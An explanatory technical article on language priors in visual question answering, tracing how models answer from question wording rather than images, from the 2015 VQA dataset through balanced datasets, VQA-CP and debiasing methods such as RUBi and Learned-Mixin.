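# Language priors overriding visual evidence in multimodal AI models

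## What it means for a model to answer from words instead of the image

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Today's VQA systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. An old weakness of these systems is that they often answer from the wording of the question and from stored knowledge, even when the image shows something else. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to introduce ViSiP-Bench, a test made of such conflicts. A boy in a picture has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked only what he wrote, most mainstream models answer 114.

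The mistake is understandable, because 114 is the right answer to a closely related question. A model that knows arithmetic could produce it without seeing the boy's answer. Researchers call this kind of expectation, formed from the words alone, a language prior.

### A classifier with two inputs

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images and had ten people answer each question. For photographs, about 89% of the answers were a single word, so a model could pick from a fixed list instead of composing a reply. Their model chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of all answers in the training and validation data.

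The model processed the image and the question separately. An image network, already trained to classify photographs, turned the picture into 4,096 numbers, while a second network read the question word by word and produced 2,048. The model mapped both to vectors of 1,024 numbers, multiplied these element by element, and passed the product through a small network that scored each candidate answer. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) write the whole process as a function f(q, v), where q is the question and v the visual features. The output is a list of K scores, one per candidate, with K usually a thousand or more.

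The raw scores are called logits. If the list is cut to three answers, the logits for the question "What color is the banana?" might be 3 for yellow, 1 for green and 0 for blue. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each result by the total, 23.8. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it is 0.17 if the banana in the picture is yellow and 2.17 if it is green. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over a large set of questions, images and correct answers.

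The loss depends only on the final probability, so a score of 3 for "yellow" gives the same loss whether it depends on the pixels or on the word "banana".

### The prior and the grounded answer

The language prior is P(A|Q), the probability of an answer A given only the question Q. A VQA model should learn P(A|Q,V), the probability of the answer given both the question and the image V. The prior is an average of P(A|Q,V) over all the images that might accompany the question. If nine in ten of the images that accompany the question "What color is the banana?" show a yellow banana, then P(yellow|Q) is 0.9. A model that always gave the most likely answer under P(A|Q) would say "yellow" for every image, so it would be right nine times in ten but wrong on every green banana.

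Visual grounding is the dependence of an answer on the relevant content of the image. Suppose a model is asked about a banana on a tablecloth. With the question held fixed, P(A|Q,V), the probability of an answer given the question and the image, should change when the banana changes but not when only the tablecloth does. The second condition matters because a model can respond to the wrong part of an image. Accuracy on ordinary questions is poor evidence that a model meets either condition, because the language prior and the image usually favor the same answer.

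The 2015 results were already worrying. The best model of Agrawal and colleagues answered 57.75% of open-ended questions correctly, and its question channel alone, with no image, reached 50.39%, a figure later work calls blind accuracy. People scored 83.30% with the image and 40.81% without it. The image therefore raised accuracy by about 42 points for people and about 7 for the model.

### How a current assistant takes in a picture

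Multimodal assistants are built on vision-language models, most of which have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The open model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) is typical. Its vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. Its connector, a two-layer network, merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one vector of the width that the language model takes as input. The resulting vectors are visual tokens, the counterpart of the words and word pieces into which a language model divides text. The number of visual tokens depends on the image's resolution. In the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a 224×224-pixel image becomes 256 tokens.

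The third part is a pretrained language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in the previous Qwen generation, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like any other token. The model then relates the image to the words by attention, which updates the vector at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions. The network computes the weights anew for every input, so a word's vector can take in a lot of information from an image patch or almost none.

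The answer then comes out one token at a time. In the notation above, and following the formula in *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run:

P(answer | Q, V) = P(y₁ | Q, V) × P(y₂ | Q, V, y₁) × P(y₃ | Q, V, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is a softmax like the one in the banana example, but over the model's whole vocabulary. For a model that writes numbers digit by digit, 110 and 114 have the same first two digits, so the third factor determines which of the two is more likely. There, a 0 that only the picture supports competes with a 4 that arithmetic supports.

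This design changes where the prior comes from. The 2015 classifier learned it largely from its VQA training set. A current language model has learned a lot about bananas and sums from text before it processes its first image. The Qwen Team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on roughly a trillion more, some of it text without pictures. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute such models' reliance on memorized textual patterns to the language part's text training, which far exceeds the rest of the training in quantity, diversity and computing budget.

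Some models do not follow the three-part plan. Brown and colleagues list Kimi K3, whose makers train the vision encoder from scratch along with the language model, and recent models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab that have no separate encoder. In Brown and colleagues' own controlled comparison, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder did worse on visual questions, especially in reading text and charts. The loss in all their designs covered only text tokens, so an image affected training only insofar as it helped to predict words.

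### Four failures that end in the same answer

A model that answers 114 may have gone wrong in any of four ways, and the answer by itself does not tell which.

| Failure | In the case of the boy's sum | What the picture does to the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded well enough | The encoder's output does not separate 110 from 114 | Little or nothing |
| Encoded but not used | The model's internal vectors contain the digits, but the output hardly depends on them | Little or nothing |
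| Used but overruled | The picture makes 110 more probable, and 114 still comes out ahead | A shift, but too small |
| Never received | No image reached the model | Nothing |

Poor encoding is the most ordinary of these and has nothing to do with language. Many encoders learn by matching images to captions, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that this training favors high-level meaning and discards texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. The strokes that separate a 0 from a 4 in small handwriting are this kind of detail, and the language model cannot recover them once the encoder has discarded them. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gives an idea of the proportions, at least for scientific images. It labeled the wrong answers of 28 models, and limited visual precision had the largest median share, at 33.4%, followed by prior knowledge overriding the image, at 21.5%.

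The two failures also respond differently to step-by-step prompting. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked models to count crowded objects, which strains perception, and to describe objects edited to defy expectation, such as a squirrel with spiky quills. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the edited objects for eight of the nine Qwen and InternVL models tested with and without it, but lowered accuracy on counting for all nine. This suggests that the two failures don't come from a single weakness.

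Comparing a model with its own vision encoder can show whether it fails to use visual information it has encoded. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Hidden in plain sight*, using tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between images. Reading answers directly from the encoder worked far better than using the full model, which often dropped to near chance even though the visual information remained accessible at every stage. Training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connector. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that models encode reliable visual evidence but underuse it.

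The standard example of overruling is a blue banana. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave ten open models pictures of objects in the wrong color. The models' internal vectors encoded the blue about as strongly when they answered "yellow" as when they answered "blue". Across models, success correlated with the gap between the logits for the two answers at the last layer, not with the strength of the encoding. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examines the text's role in overruling. Models that had correctly answered separate questions about the visual evidence still did worse on the final question when the prior was very strong. Rewording the text to weaken the prior, while keeping the same visual cues in it, could change the answer.

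The blue-banana paper's title is broader than its results with bananas justify. The color of a large object is among the easiest things in an image to encode, so the result does not carry over to faint handwriting or a hairline crack. The difference between "not used" and "overruled" is also a matter of degree. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) similarly distinguishes a dominant prior from visual cues that fail to produce a strong enough preference for the right answer, but a model whose probabilities barely change when it is given the image could fit either description.

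In the last kind of failure, the image never reaches the model. The upload fails, or software between the user and the model drops the file, and the model answers anyway. Sometimes it responds with a mirage, a confident description of an image it never received.

The model's answers alone are not enough to tell the four apart. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trains small classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model, then compares the probes' results with the model's replies. If the encoder probe can recover the 110 but the model still replies 114, a sharper encoder probably won't fix the error.

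### Why a prior is worth having

The prior P(A|Q) belongs in the correct calculation because, by Bayes' rule, P(A|Q,V) is proportional to P(A|Q) multiplied by P(V|A,Q), the probability of such an image if that answer were true. Suppose the prior favors yellow over green by nine to one for a banana's color. A sharp photograph that is a thousand times as likely if the banana is green as if it is yellow makes the odds about 111 to one for green. A dim, grainy photograph that is only twice as likely if the banana is green leaves yellow ahead by nine to two, so "yellow" is the better answer. The prior should therefore decide the answer when the visual evidence is weak, but not when it is strong.

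Many questions also require knowledge that the picture doesn't contain. Agrawal and colleagues had ten people judge each of 10,000 questions from their dataset. For 47.43% of the questions, at least three of the ten thought answering required common sense. Every question in a later benchmark, *OK-VQA* (2019), requires outside knowledge. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking how many fungal plants are in a picture, where a model has to know what "fungal" means before it can count them.

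Suppressing priors across the board can reduce a model's accuracy too much to be worthwhile. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues tested a training method that penalizes the answers a model gives to an empty image. When Qwen3-VL-8B got a question wrong without the picture, it gave the same wrong answer with the picture 42.67% of the time before this training and 32.05% after. But its score on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual reasoning across academic subjects, fell from 55.90 to 41.88, and its score on questions about everyday photographs fell from 71.50 to 53.08.

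If a teacher asks whether the boy got his sum right, the model needs both the 110 he wrote and the 114 that arithmetic gives. Knowing the correct answer does harm only when the teacher asks what he wrote and the model answers 114 even though the 110 is legible.

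## How models learn to answer from the question alone

Agrawal and colleagues wanted the questions in their 2015 dataset, now known as VQA v1, to require the picture. They told crowd workers that a "smart robot" could already name objects and recognize scenes, and asked them to stump it with a question that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. The dataset still had strong links between the wording of a question and its answer, and models trained on it learned those links.

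### Questions written with the picture in view

The problem arose because workers saw the picture while they wrote questions about it. People rarely ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a picture without one, so the question itself is evidence that the picture contains one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, call this visual priming bias and credit Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, with pointing it out. In VQA v1, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without using the image or the rest of the question, scores 87% on those questions.

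Researchers group questions into types by their first few words, and some answers are especially common in types with many possible answers too. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Priming is probably only part of the cause, since the answers also depend on which sports and how many objects the photographs show.

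Priming can even produce a prior that contradicts what is normally true. VQA v1 also included clip-art scenes, and Zhang and colleagues found that answering "no" to questions about these scenes beginning "Are there leaves on" scored 98.18%. Many of the scenes had trees full of leaves, but people asked about leaves only when the trees were bare. Other patterns came from the contents of the clip-art library. It had no rain, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no".

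People would not know patterns like these from common sense, and a comparison with people suggests that models learned them from the dataset. On "Is there" questions, people who could not see the image scored 72.48%, while a model that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the questions without the images scored 86.50%. On "What sport" questions, people scored 17.86% and the model scored 37.96%. Answers had to match exactly, so the model also benefited from having learned how annotators usually phrased their answers, but that can't explain much of the gap on questions answered "yes" or "no".

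### The first models without images

*Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) reported results for question-only models in May 2015, the month VQA v1 appeared. It used DAQUAR, an earlier set of 12,468 questions and answers about indoor scenes. The best model scored 19.43% with images and 17.15% without. People who answered without images scored about 7%.

Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, found a similarly small gap on a reduced version of DAQUAR, where their best models scored 36.94% with images and 32.73% without. They also built a dataset, COCO-QA, by turning image captions into questions. They discarded answers that were too common or too rare, which cut the share of the most common answer from 24.98% to 7.30%. On COCO-QA, their best models scored 57.84% with images and 37.52% without. Ren and colleagues suspected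 that vision was part of the problem in the earlier test, because their image network had been trained on photographs that looked very different from the cluttered rooms in DAQUAR. A small gap between models with and without images can therefore reflect poor vision as well as a strong prior.

The VQA v1 results show both causes. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, and giving the most common answer for each question type scored 37.54%. Adding the image to a simple model of the question's words raised accuracy on "What sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12% but lowered it on "How many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%. The image network summarized the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognize a tennis court but not to count zebras.

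The problem persisted when models were given answer choices. On Visual7W, a dataset with four choices per question, *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016) found that a model given only the question and a candidate answer performed competitively.

### How much the image can reduce the loss

A shortcut is a pattern in training data that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability the task is meant to test. Entropy, written H, shows why training favors the shortcut of answering from the question alone. It measures how uncertain an answer is. For a single question, it is the sum of −P × ln P over the possible answers, where P is each answer's probability, and its unit is the nat.

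A model that ignores the image cannot get its average cross-entropy loss below H(A|Q), the entropy of the answer A given the question Q. It reaches that floor by learning the prior P(A|Q) exactly. For a model that also uses the image V, the floor is H(A|Q,V). The most that the image can reduce the loss is therefore

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

Suppose that 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, the rest are green, and every photograph is clear enough to settle the matter. H(A|Q,V) is then zero, and

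H(A|Q) = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 nats.

Using the image can reduce the loss by at most about 0.20 nats per question. If half the bananas were yellow and half green, it could reduce the loss by up to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Learning from the words alone can reduce the loss much more. A classifier that starts by assigning equal probability to 1,000 candidate answers has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. Learning that the answer to this question is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise reduces the loss to 0.20 nats, so the words account for 97% of the possible reduction.

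Once the model has learned the prior, the training signal for further improvement is weak. Each training example changes an answer's score in proportion to the gap between the probability the model gave that answer and the correct value, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer to 95 out of 100 banana questions is "yellow", and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95. Those 95 questions push the score for "yellow" up, with a gap of 0.05 each, and the other five push it down, with a gap of 0.95 each. Both totals are 4.75, so they cancel for any weight that responds only to the question. Further improvement has to come from weights that respond to the image, and only five of the 100 images show a green banana.

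A network may learn to recognize color fairly well without changing any of its answers. Suppose it learns to tell yellow from green with 90% reliability. Among 1,000 bananas, it will correctly flag 45 of the 50 green ones as green, but it will also flag 95 of the 950 yellow ones. Only about a third of the flagged bananas are green, so "yellow" is still the best answer even for those. The loss falls by about 0.08 nats, and accuracy stays at 95%. If half the bananas were green, the same ability would reduce the loss by 0.37 nats and raise accuracy from 50% to 90%.

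None of this proves that a model will ignore images. Using them still lowers the loss by 0.20 nats, and with enough data and training a model should eventually learn to use them. The calculation also assumes perfectly fitted models. In the general formula from *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026), the measured benefit of an image is the difference between the two entropies plus a term for how far the model's predictions, with and without the image, are from the true probabilities.

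Current models are trained with a loss computed over every word of an answer, and most words depend little on the image. In training data for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, Lee and Hwang found that the image reduced the loss on one instance of "black" by 6.08 but on an instance of "the" by only 0.03. They hypothesize that weighting all words equally, in datasets full of questions answerable from text, is a main cause of language bias in current models. *DICS* (2026), a method for selecting training data, likewise compares the loss with and without the image to find examples that depend on the image.

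In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained a 323-million-parameter model with no pretrained vision encoder and tracked how much images helped it during training by replacing them with plain gray ones. Between one billion and 40 billion training tokens, the model's loss on text accompanying document images fell by 0.83 nats, but switching to a gray image never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement came from learning the language. The image mattered more on general VQA data, where the final loss was 1.37 nats per token with a gray image and 1.09 with the real one.

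With a pretrained encoder, the corresponding losses were 1.62 and 1.02. Part of that wider gap arises because a model that has come to rely on images predicts worse without them, not because it uses them better. These models were small, and Ge and colleagues found that publicly released models drew far more information from document images. Even so, a falling training loss is weak evidence that a model is learning to use images.

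### What the 2016 models did with a question

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested whether trained models behaved as this reasoning predicts. They examined the two-channel classifier from the original VQA paper and two newer models that use attention to weight parts of the image: the hierarchical co-attention model, which also weights parts of the question, and MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

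The first test used 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 different images, and measured how often a model gave the same answer for at least half of a question's images. The second test kept the image but cut off the question partway, and checked whether the model's answer already matched its answer to the full question.

| Model | Accuracy on VQA v1 | Questions given one answer on at least half the images | Questions whose answer was settled after half the words |
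|---|---|---|---|
| Two-channel classifier | 54.13% | 56% | 40% |
| Hierarchical co-attention | 57.02% | 42% | 49% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 40% | 45% |

The first test is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because a model that answers a question only with "yes" or "no" must give one of those answers for at least half the images, however well it interprets them. The comparison between models is more useful, because all three answered the same questions and the attention models gave the same answer across images less often.

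The second test measured how much of the question a model uses. For the question "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the two-channel classifier answered "2" after the words "How many" and kept that answer through the rest of the question. With half of each question, the three models achieved between 67% and 74% of their accuracy with the full question. With the image and no question, the two-channel classifier scored only 24%.

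Models that repeated an answer were often right. On questions where a model gave the same answer for between 50% and 55% of the images, the three models' average accuracies were 56%, 60% and 73%, higher than their overall accuracies. "What covers the ground?" is an extreme case, because annotators asked it only when the ground was covered with snow. Repeating an answer failed on unusual images. For example, the two-channel classifier got the color of a green traffic cone wrong. Its training data included questions about the color of traffic cones, but the cones in the closest examples were orange.

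Agrawal, Batra and Parikh say this behavior is in some sense "correct", since the training objective is meant to capture the statistics of the dataset. On that view, the obvious way to change the behavior is to change the dataset.

### Two images for every question

To keep models from answering from the question alone, a dataset needs a higher H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not be enough, because half of all yes/no answers could be "no" while the answer to "Is there a clock" was still nearly always "yes".

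Zhang and colleagues balanced a set of clip art scenes by asking workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer to a yes/no question flipped, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. On the original scenes, their model scored 79.20% and a blind version, which didn't see the image, scored 78.90%, so the image barely improved the score. When trained and tested on the balanced scenes, the two versions scored 74.65% and 63.33%.

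Workers could not edit photographs so easily. Goyal and colleagues therefore searched for existing photographs that would do the same job, and extended the idea to all kinds of questions. The result was VQA v2, which they built as follows:

1. Starting from an image, a question and its answer in VQA v1, a program finds the 24 most similar images, using the vectors an image network computes for them.
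2. A worker looks at the 24 images and picks one for which the question still makes sense but the answer is different. "What is the woman doing?" requires another picture with a woman in it.
3. Ten other workers answer the question for the new image, and their most common answer becomes the new label.

The finished dataset had about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as VQA v1. The entropy of the answers, averaged over question types, rose by 56%.

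Goyal and colleagues then compared a question-only model with several full models. The table gives their results for MCB, the strongest of the full models, including when it was trained on a v2 training set cut to roughly the size of v1's.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB, with the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v1 | 48.21% | 60.36% | 12.15 points |
| v1 | v2 | 41.40% | 54.22% | 12.82 points |
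| v2, cut to v1's size | v2 | 41.47% | 56.08% | 14.61 points |
| v2, full | v2 | 43.01% | 59.14% | 16.13 points |

MCB lost about six points when it moved from the v1 test to the v2 test, and almost 11 on yes/no questions. Lost priors could explain the drop, but so could the need to tell similar images apart in the v2 test. The third row gives better evidence that balanced training helped. Training on v2 instead of v1, with roughly the same amount of data, did not help the question-only model but raised MCB's score by nearly two points, which must have come from better use of the image. The improvement was modest, and the co-attention model's pair accuracy (the share of image pairs on which it got both answers right) rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%.

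### Why the pairs did not remove the prior

A question-only model still scored 43.01% on VQA v2, for several reasons.

First, many questions never got a proper counterpart. For 22% of them, workers reported that none of the 24 images would work, and for about 9% the ten new answers produced the same label as before. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) puts the share of questions that the method failed to cover at 29%. The method tended to fail where the prior was strongest. Goyal and colleagues found that workers typically gave up when an object was too small to appear in the similar images, or when they needed something rare, such as a banana that wasn't yellow.

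Pairing also does less for open questions than for yes/no questions. A complete yes/no pair contains one "yes" and one "no", so the question alone gives no clue to the answer. A complete "How many" pair only has to contain two different numbers, so "2" could be the answer for one image in every pair, or half of all images. In VQA v1, "2" was the answer to 39% of these questions, and pairing alone would not have required that share to fall. In practice, the most common answers did become less frequent. Among sports, "baseball" slightly overtook "tennis" and rarer sports gained, but those two remained the most common answers.

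The scoring rule also helps a model that guesses. An answer's score is the number of annotators who gave it divided by three, capped at 1. If seven people say "yes" and three say "no", both answers score 1, so a model can sometimes give the same answer for both images in a pair and get full marks on each. On the balanced clip-art test, always answering "no" scored 63.85%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute scores above 50% there to this kind of partial credit.

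Balancing the answers more thoroughly doesn't eliminate guessing either. For their own dataset, GQA, Hudson and Manning generated questions from detailed annotations of each image and evened out the answers within each group of questions, including open-ended ones. A model given only the questions still scored 42.1%, compared with 54.1% for strong VQA models and 89.3% for people.

The training and test questions in VQA v2 were collected the same way, so any skew that remained in one was also in the other. A model that learned the remaining patterns still scored higher. Researchers therefore later built VQA-CP, which rearranges the data so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test.

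## Training methods built to break the shortcut

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP ("VQA under changing priors"), a benchmark built so that memorizing common answers would no longer produce a good score. It reuses the questions, images and answers of the earlier datasets and changes only which ones a model trains on. It soon became the usual test for debiasing methods, which change training or decoding to make a model rely less on language priors. The methods below raised the best score on its second version from 31% to 55%. These results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from small classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, so they provide little direct evidence about current vision-language models.

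### How VQA-CP rearranges the data

VQA-CP is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its answer patterns deliberately differ from those in the training data. The answers to VQA v2's official test questions are not public, so Agrawal and colleagues merged its training and validation sets and divided them again:

1. They put all questions with the same question type and the same answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to another group.
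2. A program goes through the groups and puts each one in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each step, the program lists the words in the test groups' question types and answers that no training group contains yet. It then moves the unassigned group that covers the most of these words into the training set.
4. When the test set holds about a third of the data, all the remaining groups go into the training set.

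Because whole groups move together, a combination of question type and answer that is common in training should not appear in the test. In VQA-CP v2, the version made from VQA v2, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. The third step keeps the vocabulary familiar, and 99.01% of the content words in VQA-CP v2's test questions also occur in its training questions. The training set has about 438,000 questions and the test set about 220,000.

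| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Two-channel classifier | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Neural module network | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| Stacked attention network (SAN) | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The first row is above zero on VQA-CP v2 because annotators didn't always agree, so many questions have more than one accepted answer. Every model lost at least 23 points. The two-channel classifier lost the most, almost 32, perhaps because it processes images less powerfully than the other models that use them. The neural module network, which is assembled from specialized parts to suit each question, scored slightly below SAN on VQA v2 but above it on VQA-CP v2.

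These drops in accuracy show that the models relied on priors from training, but not that they relied on them too much. Even a model that combined the prior and the image exactly by Bayes' rule would lose accuracy on these tests. If a photograph of a banana were too blurry to outweigh the prior, the model would answer "yellow", which is usually right in training but usually wrong in a test where most bananas are green.

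### Recognizing first and answering second

Agrawal and colleagues proposed the Grounded Visual Question Answering model (GVQA) along with the new test. An ordinary VQA model uses the question to decide both what to look for and what kind of answer to give. GVQA assigns these jobs to separate parts, which makes it harder for the model to learn that the answer to a question about a plate's color is usually "white".

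When GVQA is given the question "What color is the dog?", a simple rule removes the question type, so the part that examines the image receives only "dog". That part attends to the dog and runs about 2,000 small classifiers, each for a single concept such as "black" or "furry". Another part reads the whole question, without the image, and predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, in this case colors. A final network combines the two outputs and chooses "black" because it is the recognized concept that is also a color.

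GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the image classifiers have detected any.

The concept classifiers need no extra labels, because Agrawal and colleagues took the concepts from the training questions and answers. They assumed that an object has at most one dominant color, so a red bus serves as a negative example for "blue."

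GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it extends. Its advantage averaged 7.14 points over four splits made with different random seeds. Agrawal and colleagues presented it as a first step toward models that are visually grounded by design.

In tests on the version of VQA-CP made from VQA v1, GVQA's accuracy fell from 39.23% to 27.28%, close to SAN's 26.88%, when an ordinary question encoder replaced the component that extracts words such as "shorts" from yes/no questions. Nearly all of GVQA's gain over SAN on that dataset therefore depended on its separate handling of yes/no questions. Removing the separate training loss for visual concepts raised accuracy to 40.95%. On ordinary VQA v2, where language priors still help, GVQA scored 48.24%, almost four points below SAN.

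### Removing the answer from the question encoding

GVQA needs training in several stages, and its design is hard to transfer to other models. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) instead adds a penalty that works with most VQA models. These models have a question encoder that turns the question into a vector. If this vector is enough to predict the answer, the later layers can ignore the image with little loss of accuracy.

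To prevent this, they attached a small question-only network, f_Q, which receives the vector but no image, and trained it against the main model:

min over f, g, h and max over f_Q of: L_VQA − λ_Q × L_QA

Here h encodes the image, f predicts the answer from both encodings, and L_VQA is the main model's usual loss. L_QA is the loss of the question-only network, and λ_Q sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the question-only network's weights to reduce L_QA. The question encoder receives the same gradient with its sign reversed, which makes the answer harder to predict from the encoder's output vector.

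Too strong a penalty removes useful information as well. The vector may no longer even indicate that a "What color" question needs a color as its answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a second term, which training tries to increase:

L_H = H(f_Q(q)) − H(f(v, q))

This term is the entropy of the question-only network's prediction minus the entropy of the full model's prediction, where q and v are the two encodings. It resembles H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V), the most that an image can reduce the loss, but it uses the networks' own outputs instead of the true probabilities. If the question-only network gives yellow and green 50% each, and the full model gives green 95% and yellow 5%, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.20 nats, so the term is 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if the full model gave 95% to the wrong color, because the term rewards the full model's confidence whether or not its answer is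 correct, and only the ordinary loss rewards correct answers.

With SAN as the main model, the adversary alone raised the VQA-CP v2 score from 24.96% to 27.24%, the entropy term alone to 25.75%, and the two together to 33.29%. The Bottom-Up Top-Down model (UpDn) gained less, rising from 39.74% to 41.17%. UpDn uses an object detector to select image regions and weights them according to the question. Most later methods build on UpDn.

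Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the penalty reduced the memorization of dataset biases. They found that a question-only network answered 24.84% of the training questions correctly from the ordinary SAN's question encoding, but only 13.85% from the penalized one. This shows that the penalized encoding contained less information about the answer, but not that the model made better use of the image.

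They also pointed out that VQA-CP has no validation set, the separate data researchers normally use to choose settings such as λ_Q. This problem affected later work too. A suitable validation set would need priors unlike those of both the training set and the test set, and it is unclear what that would mean for yes/no questions. They tried a small range of settings and reported the best results.

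### Letting a second branch absorb the prior

Another approach leaves the question encoding unchanged and captures the prior in a separate branch, which receives only the question and helps produce the answer during training. Once this branch accounts for the common answers, training pushes the main model less to learn them. At test time, the main model answers without the branch.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the branch to compute a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate answer. RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by the mask before computing the loss:

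masked scores = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(nn(q))

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, nn is the question-only network, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A separate loss trains the question-only branch to predict the answer from the question, without changing the question encoder that the branch shares with the main model.

The paper's example is a question about the color of a banana. The question-only branch has learned that the answer is usually "yellow", so the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for "green" and "white". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of the right answer from about 0.50 to 0.30 and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.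 Training therefore puts less weight on examples that the question alone can settle and more on those where the question misleads.

RUBi raised one architecture's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, and reached 44.23% with UpDn. A simpler method, sampling the training questions so that all answers within a question type were equally common, reached 42.11% on the first architecture. On ordinary VQA v2, RUBi lowered accuracy by about two points, from 63.10% to 61.16%.

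Cadene and colleagues wrote that RUBi implicitly forces a model to use both the question and the image, but their supplementary tests give little evidence that it changes which parts of the image a model attends to. They measured the rank correlation between the models' attention and maps of the regions that people had found relevant. People score 0.623 on this measure. Training with RUBi raised the correlation from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own architecture and lowered it from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn.

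Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, started from a more explicit probability argument. They first trained a bias-only model that received nothing but the question type. They then froze it and trained the main model in combination with it. In the simplest version, the combined probability of each answer is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

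p̂ ∝ p × b

Here p comes from the main model and b from the bias-only model. Suppose nine bananas in ten are yellow, and the bias-only model gives yellow 0.9 and green 0.1. If the main model gives both colors equal probability, the product after rescaling is still 0.9 and 0.1, and the average loss is 0.33 nats. If the main model learns the same prior, the product becomes 0.81 to 0.01, or about 0.99 and 0.01 after rescaling. The average loss rises to 0.45 nats because the combination is far too confident that the green bananas are yellow. The main model can reduce the loss only by learning something the bias-only model has not learned.

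The argument assumes that, once the right answer is known, an example's biased features carry no information about its other features. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false, on sentence pairs with three possible labels. They added a clue to the label but made it random in some examples, and the main model could identify those examples. For them, an unbiased model should give the label suggested by the clue a probability of about 33%, but the main model gave it only 22.5%. It had learned to cancel the bias-only model's expected contribution, and it kept making this correction after they removed the bias-only model.

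Their improved version, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

The weight g(x) is learned and cannot be negative. In the planted-clue test, the suggested label now received 34.5%. In the VQA-CP training data, g(x) was 5.61 for a "How many animals?" question whose answer was the usual "2", and 0.17 for a "How many birds?" question whose answer was 17.

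Learned-Mixin has a loophole, because the main model can set g(x) to zero and learn the prior itself. To close it, Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty:

R = w × H(softmax(g(x) × log b))

The constant w sets the penalty's strength. In the banana example, this entropy falls from 0.69 nats when g(x) is 0 to 0.33 when it is 1 and 0.07 when it is 2, so the penalty pushes training to keep using the bias-only model.

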